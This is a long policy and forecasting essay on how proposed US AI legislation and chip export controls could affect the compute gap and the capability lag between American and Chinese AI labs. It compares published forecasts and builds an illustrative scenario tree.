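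The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of progress. It would let CAISI require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to their models, and compute is the most obvious input. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power to stop models as limited to serious and immediate dangers.

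Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require a licence before a developer releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version focused on independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The narrower AI Kill Switch Act, from July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or switch them off, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

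California could act before Congress. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so a state law could affect most frontier AI development.

| Proposal | Main power | Would it change a compute forecast? |
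|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Limits on growth in capabilities or inputs; tests before internal or public use | Yes, if the regulator limits compute |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Not directly; it would delay releases |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation; power to block dangerous models | Not directly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow or switch off a system | No |
| California package | Temporary moratorium on self-improving AI | Possibly, but it would mainly affect algorithmic progress |

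Requiring a licence to release a model doesn't stop a lab from training it on schedule and using it for its own research. The public release and the revenue from it would come later, but the lab's next model might still arrive on time. The SAFE AI Act goes further because the government would also test models before a company used them internally. If the government blocked a model, the lab couldn't use it for research, which matters more as AI does more of that work.

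The draft sets no figure for the growth of compute, so its effect would depend on the regulator. Suppose CAISI let training compute double each year instead of growing fivefold, while algorithms kept improving tenfold a year. Effective compute would grow 23% more slowly, and a milestone 24 months away would take about 31 months. This calculation leaves out any effect the limit would have on research, so the delay could be longer.

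Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though its emergency powers would take effect much sooner. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it would grow about elevenfold in those 18 months. The act also has to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the act has only one Republican backer and President Trump could veto it.

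Other drafts would give the government less power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September proposal that would also have overridden state AI laws, including any California moratorium. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), a bill that Anthropic circulated in October would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The existing trend therefore remains the best starting point for forecasting American compute. A limit under the SAFE AI Act is an unlikely but important alternative from about 2029.

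A limit on American labs alone would give Chinese labs a chance to catch up. If American training compute stopped growing, both countries used the same methods, and China started with a tenth of the compute, China would catch up in 2.5 years with its compute growing 2.5-fold each year. If chip controls held that growth to 1.5-fold, it would take 5.7 years. Export controls barely change the pace of the frontier by themselves, but they could more than double how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

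## Putting controls into a forecast

Most published forecasts of the AI race between the United States and China take export controls into account, but few model them. The forecaster usually assumes some level of enforcement and bases the rest of the forecast on it. Two people with the same data on chips can therefore predict very different lags between the two countries because they disagree about what the two governments will do.

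### The compute behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research by the end of 2027. Its figures for computing power come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

Dean projects that the world's chip supply will grow about 2.25-fold a year, as chips become 1.35 times as efficient and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. The 1.65 figure is based on the two tightest bottlenecks, advanced packaging and HBM. Dean expects capacity for each to double every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. On these assumptions, the world's stock grows from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

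China's share is closer to an assumption. Dean puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at 14% at the end of 2024 and about 13% three years later. These figures include half of the compute outside the United States and China, which Dean guesses Chinese companies rent or smuggle. Policy enters the forecast only through Dean's expectation that American controls "stay poorly enforced". The forecast has no number for enforcement that a reader could change to see the effect of a stricter rule.

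The lag depends more on a second assumption in the scenario, that China pools its compute in one national project starting in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a follow-up, gives that project 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company 15% to 20%, a gap of only 1.5 to 2 times. At the older growth rates (compute 2.5-fold and algorithms 3.5-fold a year), the lag formula gives two to four months, close to the scenario's three to six. Without pooling, the gap would be much larger. Dean estimates that all Chinese developers together devoted only 2% to 3% of the world's compute to building advanced AI in 2024. If a Chinese project had 2% and the American leader had 17.5%, the leader would have nearly nine times as much compute, and the project would lag by about a year.

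AI Futures Project also assumes that researchers can't make up for missing chips. It grants that China might one day have two to four times as much talent, but replies that in its own model even a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a fourfold advantage would still speed up progress 1.9 times if every doubling of talent had the same effect. The group's better reply is that methods leak too quickly for either country to keep an advantage in them for long.

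### How that forecast has done

Dean's forecast of the world total has held up well so far. He expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and King's count of chips sold from 2022 to 2025 is about 20 million. Dean's forecast for 2026 was probably too low. He expected the whole industry to produce 25 million H100e that year, while Epoch AI projects 23 million from Nvidia alone.

The forecast was also close on China's share for 2025. ChinaTalk puts the compute available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100e, which is 14% of King's total. But the uncertainty is large, and 2025 is a weak test of a forecast made in April of that year.

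China's share of world AI compute probably fell in 2026. Its total would reach 4.4 million H100e after adding about 100,000 legal H200s, the 620,000 H100e that trade figures suggest were smuggled, and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production. Adding Nvidia's output alone would bring the world total to 43 million, so China would have about 10%. To keep its share at 13%, China would have had to rent another 1.2 million H100e abroad in one year, which is more than ChinaTalk estimates China was renting in total at the end of 2025. Counting the chips that Google, Amazon and others made would lower the share further.

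Chinese labs also haven't pooled their compute as the scenario expected. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot still train separate models, and the largest of these labs has several times the compute of the smallest. CSIS regards concentrating compute in this way as the decisive factor, and a government could do it faster than it could build chip factories. Forecasters should therefore still treat pooling as possible, even though it is behind the scenario's schedule.

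Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, reuses the AI Futures Project's figures for China's share of computing power, which are 11% in 2026 and nearly 16% by the end of the decade. It treats the 11% as plausible because Epoch AI's data on chip owners gives 11.5%. But the 11.5% is a share of electrical power, and Huawei's chips do less than half as much arithmetic per gigawatt as Nvidia's newest, so China's share of computing power is probably lower. The two forecasts shouldn't count as independent evidence, since one borrows from the other.

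### Controls as a price increase

*Why America Wins*, from AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did.

With equal prices, the gap in new compute would be fourfold. With the higher price, it is 4 × 1.6, or 6.4-fold. The controls' part of the lag is then

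ln 1.6 ÷ ln G

where G is the yearly growth in effective compute. This comes to 2.6 months at the older growth rates and 1.4 months at the newer ones (compute 5-fold and algorithms 10-fold a year).

The estimate is probably too low for late 2026. By October, a server with eight H200s cost about three times as much on mainland China's unofficial market as it had a year earlier. If all Chinese compute cost three times as much as it would without controls, the controls would account for 3.4 to 6.1 months. That is too high as an average, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad at ordinary prices. The method also assumes that a company can always get more chips by paying more, and that the controls don't affect its budget.

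### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the AI race between the United States and China could go. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off data centres abroad, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and blocks distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

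Which scenario happens depends on policy. Anthropic's essay cites estimates of Huawei's production and a study projecting that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if controls tighten, but it has no formula for converting these figures into a lead of 12 or 24 months. It also doesn't give either scenario a probability.

The lag formula offers a check on Anthropic's range. An elevenfold compute gap gives a lead of 13 months at the older growth rates, just inside the range, but only seven months at the newer ones. A 24-month lead, the top of the range, would require a 77-fold gap at the older rates and a 2,500-fold gap at the newer ones. The top of the range therefore depends on American labs also having better methods. Anthropic expects they will, because more compute allows more experiments and the best models increasingly help with research. In the extreme case where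 better methods do nothing to help a follower catch up, an elevenfold gap would mean a lead of 18 to 31 months.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would gain commercially from nearly everything it recommends, though this doesn't make the forecast wrong. The first scenario assumes that all the recommended policies work. In that scenario, Beijing doesn't retaliate, no ally turns to Chinese suppliers, and Chinese labs don't find a new way around the rules. The second scenario describes a lag much like the one researchers measured in 2026, so most of what is new in the forecast is in the first.

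The November 2026 rule has begun to test the first scenario by restricting the overseas data centres that Anthropic wanted closed to Chinese companies. If Washington enforces the rule and also reduces smuggling and distillation, but the lag is still six months at the end of 2028, the scenario was wrong about what controls can do. If enforcement is poor, a short lag will be only weak evidence against the scenario.

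### Epoch AI's outlook

Epoch AI gave a more cautious view in April 2026. It considers the gap unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of the controls and because China can't expand its chip production quickly. Epoch is uncertain about what happens after that, which depends on smuggling, rentals, future rules and how hard Beijing pushes for advanced AI.

This expectation rests on Epoch AI's weak guess that the compute gap hasn't changed much over the years, and that the capability gap has stayed about the same for that reason. The evidence is incomplete, because Epoch AI has data on the compute used to train particular models but not on the labs' total budgets. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap may be widening. In the eight months since April, the Chinese lag has stayed within its usual range on most measures and grown on a few, as Epoch AI expected, but that is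 a short period to judge by.

| Forecast | What it models | What it assumes | How policy enters | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | World chip supply and how a leading lab uses compute | China's share stays about the same; China pools its compute | Poor enforcement throughout | 3 to 6 months through 2028 |
| Anthropic | Nothing formally | Compute decides the lead; all the proposed measures work | Chooses between the two scenarios | 12 to 24 months, or a few |
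| Epoch AI | Nothing formally, but it estimates what copying saves | A compute gap of about tenfold | One reason why the gap persists | Little narrowing until 2028 or 2029 |

### How long a control takes to reach models

A forecast also needs a date for each effect. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that much of the case for chip policy fails because of timing. If transformative AI arrives before about 2028, new chip factories will come too late to matter. If it arrives slowly, the countries that use AI best will benefit most, and chips will move to wherever people pay the most for them. On this view, a ban works like a large tax, which changes prices but doesn't stop the trade.

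One participant in the discussion agrees that controls act like a tax but argues that a tax can be enough. Sanctions haven't stopped Russia from selling oil, but it got $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price in 2024 and 2025. Chip controls could likewise leave China with a tenth of America's compute without stopping every chip. The participant also objects to dividing the future into short and long timelines, since controls could matter most if decisive progress comes between 2025 and 2035.

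Cheap electricity seems unlikely to make up for worse chips at current prices, although the post also suggests it could. Dean puts the total cost of owning one H100e in 2025 at $25,000 and its power use at 750 watts. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would cost about $2,100, or 8% of the total. Even free power would therefore offset only a small part of the loss from using a chip with a quarter of the performance.

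Erich Grunewald, co-author of the early smuggling estimate, made the most useful objection by separating the controls according to what they restrict. A developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to build a model with them. A rule on chip sales therefore starts to affect models after one to two and a half years, though it affects the service to users sooner. A rule on chipmaking equipment takes longer because it has to affect chip production first. Grunewald estimates that an equipment rule from 2025 would affect Chinese models around 2030. Rules on memory and chip-design software would take effect sooner than equipment rules but later than rules on chip sales.

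The table applies these delays to rules that take effect in January 2027. The row for rented chips assumes that data centres cut off their customers immediately.

| What the rule restricts | Effect on computing power | First effect on new models |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Immediate | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Sales of finished chips | Within 6 to 12 months | Early 2028 to mid-2029 |
| HBM and chip-design software | Between chips and equipment | Between chips and equipment |
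| Chipmaking equipment | Around 2030 | Around 2032 |

Stockpiles make the delays longer. Because Huawei had stockpiled HBM, the December 2024 rule should have its full effect on the company's production only in 2027, and on models about a year later. A forecaster who looked for that effect in 2026 models would wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect.

The post eventually concedes that export controls on chips would probably matter, but it still doubts the value of policies to build more factories at home. A government can stop shipments almost immediately, while a newly announced plant may take five years to make its first chips, as TSMC's did in Arizona.

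### When decisive progress comes

The value of a control therefore depends on when one expects the most important advances. The AI Futures Project expects them in 2027 and 2028. On that timeline, almost only chip sales, smuggling and rentals matter, because China's own chip industry would develop too late. The group says its conclusion reverses if those advances come in the 2030s, when China could be in a strong position. It expects significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and only in the late 2030s if the United States also enforces strict controls on equipment and components.

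Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* suggests that loosening the controls may be right if AI far beyond human ability isn't close. It also discusses an argument for tightening them if such AI is close.

That advice suits finished chips better than equipment. A chip sold in 2027 will be old by 2033, so selling it does little harm if nothing decisive happens before then, but a lithography machine sold in 2027 could still be making chips in 2033. People who expect slow progress therefore have a reason to care less about chip sales and more about machine sales. Suppose a forecaster puts 40% on decisive progress before 2029, 30% on 2029 to 2031, and 30% on later dates. A new equipment rule would then matter only in the 30% of cases where decisive progress comes after 2031, while a rule on rentals could matter in nearly all cases.

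### Predictions about the lag

Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would likely match American ones that year. Heim led compute research at RAND, an American research organisation, and supported the controls. He argued that they have more effect on a whole industry than on a single model, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best model. China could still build a few excellent models, but it would have less compute for running them, for experiments and for a broad range of AI companies.

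Whether Heim's prediction came true depends on what counts as matching. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that the Chinese lag was never shorter than four months, so by that measure he was wrong. He was nearly right by the scores on Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the best Chinese model there by more than 300 points in May 2023, and that the lead was about 40 by March 2026. Heim's broader argument has held up better than his headline prediction, since Chinese lab leaders now complain that serving customers leaves them too little compute for research.

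State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* similarly predicted that a Chinese lab would reach first place on a major leaderboard, but this has not happened so far. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on one in July 2026. However, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire cites a joint American and British assessment that put it about six months behind in hacking. In December, American models held the top ten places on the Intelligence Index.

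Forecasting platforms, which combine many people's predictions, have made errors in both directions. In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024) asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) within a year. The crowd's final forecast before the question closed was only 30%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached the top three in less than four months. One event isn't enough to show that 30% was a bad estimate.

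More recent forecasts may overrate China. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) collects forecasts of the American lead on three measures at the start of 2027. Metaculus users expected a lead of 2.4 to 3.1 months in October 2025, and 1.9 to 2.3 months by June 2026. The forecast for one of the measures, FrontierMath, was 2.3 months. That looks far too low unless a country other than China has done much better, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath in July 2026.

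A prediction about compute can also have a different outcome from one about capability. In Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), 14 forecasters expected a Chinese developer to train a model with that much compute 11.6 months after a Western one. Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, so the forecast pointed to early 2026. Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models of that time, used only about a twentieth of the threshold but scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which far exceeded it.

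### Predictions about the rules

Policy has been at least as hard to predict as technology. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered new controls on chips, cloud access or model weights between May and December 2025. The crowd forecast started near 55% and ended at 5%, and no such controls were introduced. But the question excluded rules aimed at a single country, so even a perfect forecast would have given no information about sales to China.

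A forecast with a short deadline can also understate a later risk. On Metaculus, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked whether the United States would restrict exports of AI software before 2026, and late in 2025 users put the chance at 18%. On a related question, they put the chance of restrictions on foreign access to generative AI through APIs at only 1.9%. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in this way less than six months after the deadline. The 1.9% forecast was reasonable for the weeks that remained, but it was a poor guide to 2026.

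Some forecasting questions have no clear answer. In March 2025, Metaculus annulled *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported* (Lawrence, 2023), a question about controlled chips reaching China. A question that depends on smuggling needs a named source and a method for the count. Otherwise, forecasters end up predicting what somebody will publish instead of how much smuggling occurs.

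### The forecast that missed Beijing's veto

The Substrate, the newsletter that published King's estimate of rented compute, also forecast that China would acquire AI chips equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 800,000 H100e. The forecast breaks the total down by source, so readers can see which parts went wrong.

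| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later estimates (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 480,000 | Below 100,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | 120,000 | About 620,000, smuggling only |
| Total | 800,000 | About 1,600,000 |

The forecast included only about half of the H200s that American rules permitted, but it assumed China was unlikely to block them. Beijing then rationed the chips, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. The company had also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next quarterly forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

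The Institute for Security and Technology warned early in 2026 that Beijing could approve imports selectively, or make companies buy Chinese chips in return. A forecaster could have given a block on imports a probability of, say, 40%. That would have lowered the expected number of H200s from 480,000 to about 290,000, but presenting two separate cases, one near 480,000 and one near zero, would have been more useful.

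The other errors were in the opposite direction, so the total was probably too low despite the missing H200s. The Substrate assumed that an HBM shortage would limit Huawei. Nearly half of Epoch AI's higher figure comes from the Ascend 950PR, which avoids the shortage by using slower memory. The later estimates are also uncertain, especially the one for smuggling, and part of the Huawei figure relies on the company's plans. Even so, their total slightly exceeds the forecast's upper bound, which corresponds to 1.5 million H100e.

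The Substrate also left out rented chips, because the renter doesn't own them. That is fine for a forecast of ownership, but anyone using it to predict capabilities would have had to add the rentals back. King later calculated that even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be adding more than 60% to China's total.

### A scenario tree

A scenario tree makes such assumptions explicit. The forecaster lists a few possible compute gaps, gives each a probability, works out the lag for each one and takes the weighted average. The gaps below are illustrative:

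- 8 times, with a probability of 0.3. Rentals continue, smuggling stays easy, or both governments let more chips through.
- 15 times, with a probability of 0.4. Enforcement stays uneven. This is close to the gap between Huawei's Horinger data centre and the largest American one.
- 30 times, with a probability of 0.3. The United States enforces the rules on smuggling and rentals, and China has to rely mostly on its own chips.

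The next branch in the forecast is copying through distillation. If distillation lets Chinese labs reach the same capability with a third of the compute, a 15-fold compute gap has the same effect as a fivefold one. The table gives the lags in months for both cases and both sets of growth rates.

| Compute gap | Older rates, no copying | Older rates, copying | Newer rates, no copying | Newer rates, copying |
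|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 11.5 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| 15 times | 15.0 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 30 times | 18.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Weighted average | 15.1 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

At the older rates, the expected lag is about 15 months without copying and 9 months with it. The lags researchers measured in 2026, mostly four to eight months, fit the newer rates better. But they would also fit the older rates if today's gap is near the lower end and copying works well, so the better fit doesn't prove the newer rates are right.

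Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, large uncertainty about chips becomes fairly small uncertainty about time. The highest gap is nearly four times the lowest, yet at the older rates the lags differ by only 7.3 months. Copying alone changes the lag by 6.1 months. If copying has a 50% chance of working, it accounts for slightly more than half of the variance in the lag. It therefore makes little sense to spend weeks estimating the number of smuggled chips and then guess at the effect of distillation.

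The order of the calculation also matters a little. Converting the average gap of 17.4 times into a lag gives 15.8 months at the older rates, while averaging the three lags gives 15.1 months. The first method gives too much weight to the largest gap, and the error would grow if the gaps were more spread out.

A new rule changes the probabilities in the tree. Suppose good enforcement of the November 2026 rule raises the probability of the largest gap to 0.5 and lowers that of the smallest to 0.1. The expected lag then rises by 1.5 months at the older rates and 0.8 months at the newer ones. Withdrawing the rule could move the probabilities the other way and shorten the lag by the same amounts. Most single decisions on chips should have effects of about this size. Someone who expects a rule to add a year to the lag must also expect it to change something else, such as the spread of methods.

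The branches also aren't independent. A government that enforces its chip rules strictly will probably try to stop distillation too, and one that relaxes them may neglect distillation. This makes the extreme cases more likely than if the branches were independent. At the older rates, the extremes are 18.8 months (a large gap without copying) and 5.4 months (a small gap with copying), much like Anthropic's two scenarios. At the newer rates they are 10.4 and 3.0 months, so even strict controls would fall short of the year that Anthropic considers possible.

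None of these branches changes the speed of the frontier itself, so a forecaster also has to include a possible limit on American labs. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. If such a limit delayed a milestone by seven months, the expected delay at that probability would be less than three weeks. That average would describe neither outcome, so a forecast should give the dates with and without the limit and the probability of each.
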